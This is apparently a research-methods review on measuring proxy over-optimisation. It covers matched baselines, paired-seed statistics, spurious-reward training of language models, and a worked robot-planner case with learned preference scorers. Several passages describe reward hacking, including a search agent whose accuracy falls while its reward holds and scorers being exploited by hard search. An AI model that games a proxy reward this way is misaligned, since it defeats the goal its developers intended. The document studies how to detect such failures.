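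Even with a full set of measurements, people can disagree about when the decline began. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while its reward held at about 0.50. The paper places the divergence between reward and accuracy at step 1,302, but its timeline marks step 1,000 as hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed rule instead of judgement by eye. The rule smooths two signals, the gap between the proxy and a clean reward and the share of high-scoring answers that use a known shortcut, and finds the first step at which both pass their thresholds. It repeats this for 12 pairs of thresholds chosen beforehand and takes the most common result. Because the rule needs a clean reward and a known shortcut, it suits experiments better than unfamiliar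 failures, but an examiner can still fix the thresholds before looking at the curve.

Some sweeps will meet all these conditions and still show no decline, because the proxy's errors are harmless. The simplest case, from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), is a proxy that exceeds the true reward by a constant and so still ranks every answer correctly. An examiner who finds no decline should report the highest pressure tested and the smallest drop the measurements could have detected.

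## Building matched baselines

A sweep in which the target falls while the proxy rises doesn't prove that the proxy caused the drop, because optimisation can lower the target in other ways. A planner that averages 256 noisy plans may execute a movement that none of them contained. Long training can make a network lose skills it had. A planner that looks only 20 steps ahead can lead a robot to fall at step 30, even if it scores every step correctly. To attribute the drop to the proxy, an examiner needs a comparison run that is subject to the same problems but not to the proxy's errors.

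The usual baselines each test a different rival explanation:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The reference controller, run unchanged | The controller was already this bad at the task |
| The same optimiser with a perfect scorer | Hard optimisation does this much harm whatever it optimises |
| The same budget with random or shuffled labels | The training procedure caused the change, whatever the labels |
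| Another method at equal distance, compute or rate of intervention | The controller moved further, used more compute or acted more often |
| A run that differs only in the labels, or in one other ingredient | Some other difference between the runs caused the gap |

### The reference controller, unchanged

Running the reference controller on the same tasks shows whether optimisation as a whole helped or hurt. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same comparison to define reward hacking. The comparison can't separate harm from a bad proxy from harm from the optimiser itself, because the reference controller uses neither the proxy nor the optimiser.

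An untouched baseline also shows how much room for improvement there was. In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) used Praxist, an automated research system, to design a controller for a simulated tokamak, a device that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. Every half millisecond, the controller corrects the voltages of 12 magnetic coils, which would otherwise follow a fixed schedule. An episode ends early if the plasma drifts out of position or touches the wall.

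Over 15 episodes of up to 100 steps, the plasma lasted 1,039 of 1,500 steps with no corrections at all. Praxist's controller kept it going for 1,264 steps, and a controller modelled on the one at a real tokamak kept it going for 1,222. The controllers could therefore add only 461 steps, of which Praxist's added 49% and the other added 40%.

### The same optimiser with a perfect scorer

In a simulator, the examiner can replace the learned scorer with the true reward and keep the optimiser, starting states and budget the same. If the target still falls under high pressure, the proxy's errors can't be the reason. A single run with the true reward isn't enough, because the two scorers may already give different results under light pressure. The examiner therefore runs each scorer at both low and high pressure.

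Write $P$ for the mean target under the perfect scorer and $L$ for the mean target under the learned one. The harm due to the proxy is the change under the perfect scorer minus the change under the learned scorer:

$$\text{harm} = (P_{\text{high}} - P_{\text{low}}) - (L_{\text{high}} - L_{\text{low}})$$

This invented example shows the percentage of attempts in which an arm opens a drawer. The examiner gives the four runs in each row the same seed, which is a number that fixes the random choices in a run.

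| Seed | Perfect, low | Perfect, high | Learned, low | Learned, high | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 80 | 82 | 57 | 21 |
| 2 | 74 | 71 | 73 | 52 | 18 |
| 3 | 90 | 84 | 87 | 67 | 14 |
| 4 | 68 | 66 | 67 | 39 | 26 |
| 5 | 79 | 73 | 75 | 60 | 9 |
| 6 | 85 | 82 | 84 | 61 | 20 |
| Mean | 80 | 76 | 78 | 56 | 18 |

Success fell by 22 points under the learned scorer and by 4 points under the perfect scorer, so the proxy accounts for 18 of the 22 points.

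The formula can give a positive number even if the target never falls. If higher pressure raises the target by 10 points under the perfect scorer and leaves it unchanged under the learned scorer, the harm is 10. In the four-plan controller from earlier, the mean target starts at 1.61. At $\eta = 3$ it is 0.40 under the learned scorer and would be 2.95 under a perfect one. The harm is therefore 2.55, the sum of a loss of 1.21 and a missed gain of 1.34. An examiner should report the change under the learned scorer next to the harm, because only a fall in the target under that scorer is over-optimisation.

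The perfect scorer will also lead the controller into different situations, where the optimiser itself may do more or less harm. The formula attributes that difference to the proxy. This is reasonable for estimating the effect of replacing the scorer, but it doesn't measure how badly that scorer ranks plans. A ceiling effect may also make the harm look too small. If the arm already opens the drawer every time at low pressure, the perfect scorer can't improve on that.

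Outside a simulator, researchers usually have to use a gold scorer in place of the perfect one. Bakshi and Bose had a simulator, and ran all four combinations as well as the cloned policy and a planner that weighted every noisy plan equally.

### Paired seeds and the confidence interval

The six harms in the table have a mean of 18 points and a standard deviation of 5.9, so the standard error is $5.9/\sqrt{6}$, or 2.4. Student's $t$ distribution gives a multiplier of 2.57 for a 95% interval with six values, so the interval runs from about 12 to 24 points.

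If the examiner had used different seeds for each combination and got the same means and spreads, the standard error would be 6.7 and the interval would run from about 4 to 32. Pairing helps because some seeds are harder than others. Seed 4 has the lowest success rate in every column, and subtracting within each seed removes most of that shared difficulty.

For two controllers run on the same $n$ seeds, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ across seeds and correlation $\rho$ between their results, the variance of the mean difference is

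$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}$$

Pairing reduces the variance if $\rho$ is positive, increases it if $\rho$ is negative, and has no effect if $\rho$ is zero. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the benefit in a simulated economy of 100 households by training a government policy with and without the option to pay a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both versions. With a training objective that combined output and equality, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The paired interval for the reduction was 0.027 to 0.052. Analysing the same 44 runs as if they were independent gave an interval from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018, which would have been inconclusive.

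The correlation between the two versions was 0.96 in that case, which is unusually favourable. Two controllers that share a seed can still face different random events, because once they act differently, they may use random numbers in a different order. A gust of simulated wind may then hit one and not the other. Separate random-number generators for the starting state, the environment and the search reduce this problem.

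The sample size is the number of training seeds, not the number of episodes. An examiner who trains six controllers and runs each for 100 episodes has a sample of six. Running more episodes measures each controller more precisely, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with retraining.

### Random and shuffled labels

In the drawer case, an examiner could shuffle the person's 300 answers among the pairs of clips, train a scorer on them and run the planner as before. The shuffled answers contain no information about which clips are better, but the amount of data and the procedure stay the same. If the target changes just as much, the content of the answers didn't cause the change.

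*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) used such controls on models that predict how students learn. A common fairness intervention removes the directions in a model that separate two groups of students. On one dataset, ASSISTments, removing four directions raised prediction error from 0.007 to 0.058. The error could have risen because the model lost group information or because it was now smaller.

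Hounzinhin and colleagues removed four random directions as a baseline for removing the group directions, repeating this 50 times on each of 25 splits of their data. In 21 of the splits, removing the group directions did more damage than any of the 50 random removals. They then ran the full procedure on shuffled group labels. This also did more damage than removing random directions, because the procedure picks directions that the model uses heavily, whatever the labels are. A comparison with random directions alone would therefore have overstated the effect of the group information.

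Shuffling should also preserve any grouping in the labels. In ASSISTments, all students in a school share a group label. Shuffling labels between students gave an error of 0.037, while shuffling them between whole schools gave 0.045. The real labels still gave a larger error, but the gap was smaller with the school-level shuffle. Similarly, if each human rater judged a whole batch of clips, an examiner should keep each batch together when shuffling.

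### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Random labels can also improve a model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with different rewards and kept everything else constant. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500.

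| Reward during training | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding correct answers gained 29.1 points over the untrained model, but only 7.7 over a coin-toss reward, which carries no information. Rewarding the model for putting an answer in the box improved on the untrained model but scored 7.6 points below the coin-toss reward. An examiner whose only baseline was the untrained model would have wrongly concluded that this proxy was useful, unless the 7.6-point difference was noise between runs.

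The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from spurious rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, the Qwen model's gains from rewards not based on correct answers ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Random rewards might therefore strengthen habits the model already has. The Qwen model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it couldn't run it. With spurious rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%, and answers with code were right much more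 often than those without.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards did not reliably raise accuracy over 650 steps. This fits their explanation, but runs without clipping varied so much between seeds that some improved by chance.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports that the Qwen model, when shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the models' internals and also attributes the gains to memorised shortcuts.

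*Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the official chat format makes the Qwen base models perform much worse, so their measured accuracy before training was probably too low. Some of the apparent gain from training may therefore come from the model adapting to the format. An examiner should test the reference controller both with the prompt and settings that suit it best and with those that suit the trained controller.

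Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and find gains in Llama and QwQ models too, which contamination of the Qwen models can't explain. In their account, a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce, so training does it less damage. They also mention experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes hurt.

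Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this account with a better-matched design. They took two checkpoints of an OLMo model, one from the end of its main training phase and one from shortly after it moved on to higher-quality data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, with identical random rewards, in 16 paired runs.

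| Answers written by | Copy that trained on them | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

Within each set, both copies saw the same wrong answers and the same lucky rewards, but the later copy gained more on average, so the number of wrong answers rewarded can't be the whole explanation. Leaked test questions are also an unlikely explanation because the problems were synthetic. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use. They use the term "reachability" for what a model can attain with further training. They have shown that the gain depends on the learner, but haven't identified what in the learner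 is responsible.

The last column also shows that one run can mislead. The run that reached 80% was the best of 16 in a group whose average gain was 4.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause of random-reward gains as unsettled, because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. An examiner therefore has to run the random-label baseline with several seeds and on the same model as the run under test, since a result from another model may not carry over.

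### Equal budgets

A controller that does more will often achieve more, whatever it optimises. Hounzinhin and colleagues found this in a simulated tutor that decides how much help to give each of 150 students over 25 turns. The tutor plans three turns ahead using a learned model and is penalised for giving help. They compared the original model with one that had the group directions removed and another that had the same number of random directions removed. They also tested a controller that planned with the simulator's own equations, which shows how much worse a tutor performs when it uses a learned model.

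When every controller had the same penalty, the one that knew the equations gave an average of 0.30 units of help. The original learned model gave 0.20, the model without group directions 0.17 and the randomly compressed model 0.12. On a scale from 0 to 1, students of the learned models finished with 0.16 to 0.40 less knowledge than students of the controller that knew the equations. Because the controllers gave different amounts of help, these results don't show that removing group information harms students.

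Hounzinhin and colleagues then adjusted each controller's penalty until all gave the same total help. When the goal was to raise average knowledge and the groups differed weakly or moderately, all the controllers came within 0.001 of each other. The models had seemed worse only because they underestimated how much help does and so gave less.

Under a different goal that also penalised a simulated measure of disadvantage, removing the group directions still did harm. At equal help and a moderate group difference, it lowered final knowledge by 0.050 and widened the knowledge gap between the groups from 0.29 to 0.42. Random compression lowered knowledge more, by about 0.12, but widened the gap less. The lost knowledge is therefore weak evidence that removing group information specifically is harmful, and the wider gap is better evidence.

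"Equal budget" can mean several things. Two tutors that give the same total help can differ in the sum of squared help, which is larger if one of them concentrates its help on a few students. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, compared controllers that adjust a language model's training settings while it trains. They gave every controller the same number of tokens and steps for the final training run, and 9.6 GPU-hours per seed. Their own controller reached 66.1% accuracy on held-out tasks, and the best rival, PB2, reached 64.5%. But PB2 trains a population of models to choose its settings, which brought its total to 40.7 GPU-hours per seed, against 10.6 for theirs. Since PB2 used more total compute, the mismatch can't explain their controller's higher accuracy. If their controller had used more, matching only the final training run would have hidden that advantage.

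When a controller can refuse to act, it and its baseline should intervene at the same rate. A safety gate that blocks nearly everything will have few failures, even if its risk estimates are poor. Hu and colleagues therefore compared two ways of calibrating their gate's risk estimates at the same acceptance rate. The average calibration error fell from 0.039 to 0.022, which stricter blocking could not have caused.

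### Changing one ingredient

Praxist's tokamak controller uses system identification, which here means measuring in the simulator how the plasma responds to each coil. These measurements give the controller the signs that determine whether to raise or lower a coil's voltage to correct the plasma's shape. In an early comparison, a controller with identified signs lasted the full episode, while a hand-tuned one lasted 57 steps. System identification seemed to explain the difference.

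But the two controllers also differed in how strongly they reacted to errors, which coils they used, which small errors they ignored and how they smoothed their commands. The system later ran a matched test that kept the trajectory and the strength of the reactions fixed and randomly flipped half of the identified signs. If the signs had been essential, the flipped controller should have performed far worse. It survived 297 steps in total, and the original survived 298. Their tracking errors on the benchmark's certification scenario were 3.49 and 3.48, respectively.

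Li and colleagues therefore report the identified signs as non-essential. One random flip might spare the signs that matter, so several different flips would strengthen the case. The test rules out the explanation that the early comparison suggested, but it doesn't show which of the other differences saved the first controller.

The same method works for labels. An examiner can train two controllers from the same starting point, with the same clips and settings, and change only who or what judged the clips. If the controllers' behavior differs more than it does between repeated runs with the same labels, the labels caused the difference. In a more extreme version, the examiner teaches two copies of a model opposite preferences.

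### How matching fails

Unequal tuning is the most common failure. Suppose a developer tries 30 temperatures with the learned scorer and only one with the perfect scorer. The learned scorer benefits from both a better temperature and the luck of picking the best of 30 results, so the harm from using it looks smaller than it is. The developer can avoid this by giving each scorer the same number of trials on separate seeds, then running the chosen settings on fresh seeds.

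A comparison can be unfair even when both systems get the same number of evaluations. Li and colleagues compared Praxist with another automated optimiser, Weco, on landing a simulated rocket. After 697 evaluations, Praxist had produced a controller that landed every time, while Weco's best controller after 793 evaluations landed 17% of the time. However, the systems used different language models and time limits, and could edit different files, so Li and colleagues treat Weco as an outside reference point, not a controlled comparison.

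Sometimes the examiner measures the two runs differently without noticing. Praxist also produced a scheduler that decides when a drone's positioning system should process a camera image. The average position error was 0.050 metres with the scheduler and 0.094 metres without it. But one version recorded when the sensor took a measurement, and the other recorded when the program published its result. Changing only this setting altered the error by a factor of about 1.75. Li and colleagues then applied the same timing rule to both versions on the ten flights where they could, and the average difference in error was less than 0.1%. They withdrew the claim that the scheduler improves accuracy and kept the claim that it saves computing time.

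A subtler mistake is to match on something that the treatment itself changes. At $\eta = 3$, the learned scorer moves the four-plan controller a KL divergence of 1.61 from its reference, while a perfect scorer moves it 0.92. The two can't be matched at 1.61, because the perfect scorer favours a plan that the reference controller chooses a third of the time, so it can move the controller at most 1.11. Matching them at 0.92 requires lowering the learned scorer's $\eta$ to 2, where the mean target is 1.74. The harm is then about 1.2, less than half of the 2.55 at equal $\eta$.

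Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Matching on $\eta$ shows what would happen if a developer replaced the scorer and kept the same settings. Matching on distance shows how much each scorer helps for the same amount of movement. Choosing between them after seeing which gives the more convenient answer is a problem.

Differences in survival time can cause the same problem. The tokamak benchmark measured tracking error over every step before an episode ended, so controllers that kept the plasma going longer were also scored on more of the difficult late steps, which made their errors look worse. On this measure, Praxist's controller scored 4.65 and its rival 4.42, where lower is better. When Li and colleagues counted only the steps that the plasma also survived without corrections, Praxist's controller did better, scoring 2.86 against its rival's 2.99. The shorter window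 makes the comparison fairer but discards the late steps, where the controllers differ most.

Finally, a well-matched comparison may have too few seeds to detect an effect. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) pairs its runs by seed. It states that its seven seeds reflect the available computing budget and doesn't claim adequate statistical power. It uses the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the paired differences by size. With seven seeds, the smallest two-sided $p$-value this test can give is $2/2^7$, or 0.016. The paper's main comparison involves eight tests, and correcting for all eight at the 5% level requires a $p$-value below 0.00625. Seven seeds can't produce a value that low however large the effect, though nine could.

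Intervals based on the $t$ distribution can look precise with even fewer seeds. Hu and colleagues report that their controller beat a simpler one by 2.42 points, with an interval from 2.12 to 2.72, from three paired seeds. An interval that narrow implies that the three differences had a standard deviation of about 0.12 points. Three values can agree that closely by chance, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be several times larger.

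A pilot run can help an examiner choose the number of seeds. If the harm has a standard deviation of 5.9 points between seeds, as in the drawer example, an examiner needs about 13 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a harm of 5 points. Detecting a harm of 2.5 points would take roughly four times as many.

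## A worked case: a robot planner and human preference labels

The drawer planner is part of a larger study in which Bakshi and Bose ran the same search on several simulated robots, using labels from crowd workers, a program and themselves. In the main experiments, the planner used the simulator's exact physics to compute where each plan would lead. This ruled out wrong predictions of the robot's movement as a cause of failure, leaving the scorer and the search as possible causes.

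### How the planner searches

The drawer planner searches with *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI). Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* to race a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. Their planner added noise to the unused part of its previous plan. Bakshi and Bose's planner instead starts from the cloned policy's plan at every step, so each search begins with what the reference controller would do in that state.

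Each noisy copy of the plan gets a weight proportional to $e^{S/\lambda}$, where $S$ is its score, so all the weight goes to the highest-scoring copy as the temperature $\lambda$ approaches zero. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback*, explain that when nothing in the system is random, the temperature must fall to zero for the search to reach the true optimum. If it falls too fast, the weighted average depends on only a few copies and becomes unreliable. Their analysis assumes that the score is correct. With a learned scorer, a low temperature can also put most of the weight on copies that the scorer overrates.

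Temperature also determines how much noise the robot executes. Averaging 256 copies equally cancels most of the added noise, but at very low temperature the robot executes a single copy with all its noise. That copy is worth executing only if its return exceeds a typical copy's by more than the noise lowers the return. On most tasks, the noise lowered the plans' true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and selecting copies with the learned scorers recovered only part of this loss.

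### Tasks, labels and baselines

Two of the tasks involve running, one with HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged robot, and the other with Hopper, which has one leg. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected the labels for *Uni-RLHF* by paying crowd workers to compare clips, and filtered the answers twice to remove careless ones. Bakshi and Bose used 2,000 pairs per robot. The crowd's answers matched the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper.

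The other main tasks use a robot arm to open a drawer, slide a plate and open a window. Here a program labelled up to 2,000 pairs, with deliberate noise, and matched the true ranking on 86–88% of them. The two researchers also labelled pairs, watching two clips side by side in random order. For the drawer, each labelled 300 pairs, including 100 that both labelled. They answered "can't tell" on 18% and 13% of pairs and were right on almost 98% of the rest. Both gave a definite answer on 73 of the shared pairs, and they agreed on all 73.

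In the table below, "no search" means the planner that weights every copy equally. It doesn't quite reproduce the cloned policy, because clipping noisy actions to the permitted range stops the noise from averaging to zero. On HalfCheetah it scored far lower than the cloned policy.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | No search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
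| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 233 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 418 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 852 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 852 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 1,051 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The figures are mean true returns over 10 or 20 runs.

### Reading the falls against the baselines

On HalfCheetah, going from gentle to hard search lowered the true return by 218 points with the learned scorer but raised it by 96 points, from 884 to 980, with the perfect scorer. By the formula for matched baselines, the harm due to the proxy is 314 points (218 + 96). Hard search with the learned scorer lost nearly everything that gentle search had gained and ended close to the no-search result.

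With the learned scorer, Hopper's return also fell, from 468 to 356, but with the perfect scorer it fell further, from 575 to 396. The same formula gives −67, so this fall is no evidence of exploitation. At low temperatures the robot toppled before the end of most episodes, which a score covering only 20 steps cannot predict. Bakshi and Bose describe the perfect scorer as losing less on Hopper, which is true when measured from the cloned policy's 502, but its lead over the learned scorer at hard search is 40 points, with a standard error of about 47.

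The arm gives clearer evidence because return under the perfect scorer held steady or rose as search got harder. The proxy therefore accounts for at least the whole fall in return under the learned scorer. With 500 synthetic labels, the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs at hard search. With one person's 300 labels, it stayed shut in all 20 runs at every temperature of 0.1 or below, although the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. Even gentle search with the human labels only matched the result without search, so these labels did not clearly help at any temperature.

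Human labels sometimes worked better than the program's synthetic labels. On the plate task, hard search scored 1,066 with 300 human labels and 499 with synthetic labels on the same pairs. With a scorer trained on 500 labels from both people, the score fell to 681, so more human labels did not make the search safer.

Search with a learned scorer helped on the window task at every label budget. Hard search raised the return to between 375 and 392, from 295 without search. Noise caused a loss of only 0.33 standard deviations on this task, while selection produced a gain of 0.7 to 1.0. Search made no real difference on a fourth arm task, pressing a button. Two tasks with a simulated hand also either showed no effect or were limiting cases.

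Within each task, the change in true return followed nearly the same curve as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n results, $ad - bd^2$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. True return rose at first for the two running robots and peaked near $d = 1$. It fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks, and rose throughout on the window task. For the drawer, the initial slope $a$ increased with the number of synthetic labels and became positive at about 1,200. With 2,000 labels, hard search scored 948 on the drawer, better than the cloned policy, but only 319 on the plate, so a number of labels that makes search safe on one task can still let it fail badly on another.

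### The pairs a person could not tell apart

It is odd that the labels with the fewest mistakes produced the worst drawer planner. Bakshi and Bose suspected the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the person had marked "can't tell". They retrained the scorer on three altered versions of the same data and ran hard search ten times with each:

| Training data | Runs that opened the drawer |
|---|---|
| All 300 pairs, in true order | 6 of 10 |
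| 245 pairs in true order, after dropping 55 at random | 6 of 10 |
| Only the 245 pairs the person decided, in true order | 0 of 10 |

The third version lacked the order of close pairs, which the planner needs because it chooses among 256 slightly different copies of one plan. Neither the amount of data nor labelling mistakes can explain the difference between the second and third versions, because both have the same number of pairs and no wrong answers. Training on "can't tell" as one half can't explain it either, because the third version left those pairs out.

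The ten runs in each row came from five scorers and two starting positions, so they are not ten independent trials. Even with correct answers on every pair, the drawer stayed shut in four of ten runs, so the missing close pairs are only part of the problem. In the distance curves, the human labels are also below synthetic labels on the same 300 pairs, but the intervals overlap.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

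Developers usually check a scorer on comparisons held out from its training. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels got 88% of these right. But when Bakshi and Bose used it to score the planner's own 256 proposals along the cloned policy's episodes, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. The human-label scorer had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%.

The scorer faces a harder problem in the search than in the check. The labelled clips came from runs with added noise ranging from none to a great deal, so many pairs contrasted a competent attempt with a clumsy one. The proposals all start from the same position and follow roughly the same plan. Suppose that the true values of the labelled clips have a standard deviation of 2 and the scorer adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and true value is then $2/\sqrt{2^2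 + 1^2}$, or 0.89. If the true values of the proposals have a standard deviation of 0.07 and the error stays the same, the correlation is 0.07. A real scorer's errors would probably also shrink on such similar plans, but not necessarily by as much as the spread in true values.

A scorer can also track the true reward better on the planner's proposals than on the labelled data. The Hopper scorer's per-step correlation with the true reward was 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 on the proposals. The correlation on proposals also predicted the effect of light optimization pressure. In 11 of 13 settings, the slope calculated from it was within 6% of the measured slope.

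In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness that an average had obscured. They trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a published model that rates camera footage. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Wrong-drawer failures made up about a sixth of all failures at the start, so the average mostly reflected easier cases. Training with Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of success instead raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the noise.

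### Two patterns of failure

Bakshi and Bose also summed the learned score over each full executed episode and compared the totals under gentle and hard search. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the total rose sharply with harder search while the true return fell. In a recorded run, the arm lifted its hand into a corner of the workspace that no labelled clip had reached and stayed there. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, and they classify it as an extremal failure.

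On the plate, and with human labels, the learned score of the executed episode fell together with the true return. At every step the planner found a plan with a high predicted score, but it executed only the first action before replanning, and the robot never achieved that score. In one run with human labels, the hand made its pulling motion about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Bakshi and Bose interpret this pattern as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step. An examiner can detect it without access to the true return by comparing the scores of the chosen plans with the score of the executed episode. This check fails when the robot actually reaches the states that the scorer overrates.

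The two drawer scorers also misranked plans. Choosing plans by the learned score changed their true return, summed over an episode, by −151 with 500 synthetic labels and −373 with human labels, compared with +632 for the perfect scorer. On the plate, these sums were positive, and the loss came from what happened after the 20 steps the planner considers. A check that only tests whether the scorer ranks short plans correctly would have passed the plate planner.

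Unfamiliar states alone don't indicate a failure. On the window task, most states the robot visited were outside the labelled data even without search, but search still helped. Bakshi and Bose present the two patterns as their interpretation of the runs, not as proven mechanisms.

### How much gain the planner can guarantee

Their bound on the damage, error spread times distance moved, takes only a few lines to prove. Let $w$ be the factor by which search multiplies a plan's weight, which averages one over the proposals, and let $e$ be the scorer's error on that plan. The proxy's gain minus the true gain is the average of $we$ minus the average of $e$. Since $w - 1$ averages zero, subtracting the mean error $\bar e$ changes nothing:

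$$\text{proxy gain} - \text{true gain} = \mathbb{E}\big[(w-1)(e-\bar e)\big] \le s\,\sigma_e$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average product of two quantities with mean zero to the product of their standard deviations, here $s$ and $\sigma_e$. The bound is reached when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight it receives. If an examiner knows only that the error spread is at most $\sigma$, the largest true gain they can guarantee is therefore the proxy gain minus $\sigma s$.

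Consider four plans with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an error spread of 1:

| Weights on the four plans (%) | Distance $s$ | Proxy gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0, 13, 33, 54 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 1.73 | 1.50 | −0.23 |

The third row is the best possible. Bakshi and Bose prove that the optimal weights are always a straight-line function of the score, cut off at zero: $w = \max(0, (S-c)/\lambda)$, where $c$ makes the factors average one. With such weights, moving slightly further raises the proxy gain by $\lambda s$ per unit of distance, while the worst-case loss grows by $\sigma$ per unit. The planner should stop where the two are equal, at

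$$\lambda s = \sigma$$

The planner can check this condition from its own weights. In the third row, $\lambda$ is 1.22 and $s$ is 0.82, so their product is 1. The same inequality limits the proxy gain to $s$ times the standard deviation of the scores, which is 1.12 here. If the error spread is 1.12 or more, the safest choice is therefore not to search.

Wang, So and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence*, had already derived a family of planners that includes the straight-line weights, MPPI's exponential weights and the all-or-nothing weights of the cross-entropy method. The argument for choosing the straight-line weights and the rule for setting their temperature are new.

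The quantity $s^2$ is the *chi-squared divergence*, another measure of how far a distribution has moved. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that language-model training should penalise it because a KL penalty is too weak. Putting all the weight on the best of 256 plans gives a KL divergence of 5.5 and an $s$ of 16. For the best of 65,536 plans, the KL divergence only doubles, but $s$ rises to 256, and the worst-case error rises with it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar bound, with $\sqrt{1+s^2}$ in place of $s$ and the error's root mean square in place of its standard deviation. Bakshi and Bose's bound is tighter. It is zero when the planner's distribution doesn't move, and it isn't affected by any error that all the plans share.

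These guarantees are very conservative. The best of 256 normally distributed scores lies about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it guarantees a gain only if the scorer's correlation with the true return exceeds 0.98. In practice, a scorer's errors rarely follow the worst possible pattern. Bakshi and Bose tested the rule on the proposals at 2,042 states, using the true error spread. The rule never lost, and it gained between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations on average. Standard hard search gained more on average in 10 of the 13 settings, but it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state. A planner that chooses 150 times per episode, with each choice leading to the next state, has many chances to reach such a state.

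### Setting the temperature from 100 comparisons

Outside a simulator nobody knows the error spread. Disagreement among five scorers is a tempting substitute, but it was up to 2.8 times too small, because scorers trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead draw 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, have someone rank each pair, and record the share $c$ on which the scorer agrees. If scores and true returns are jointly normal, the correlation between them is

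$$\hat\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(c - \tfrac12)\big)$$

Agreement on 75% of pairs gives a correlation $\hat\rho$ of 0.71, and agreement on 50% gives zero. At each step, the planner estimates the error spread by multiplying the standard deviation of its current scores by $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$. It then finds the temperature at which $\lambda s$ equals that estimate. If $\hat\rho$ is zero or negative, it weights all plans equally.

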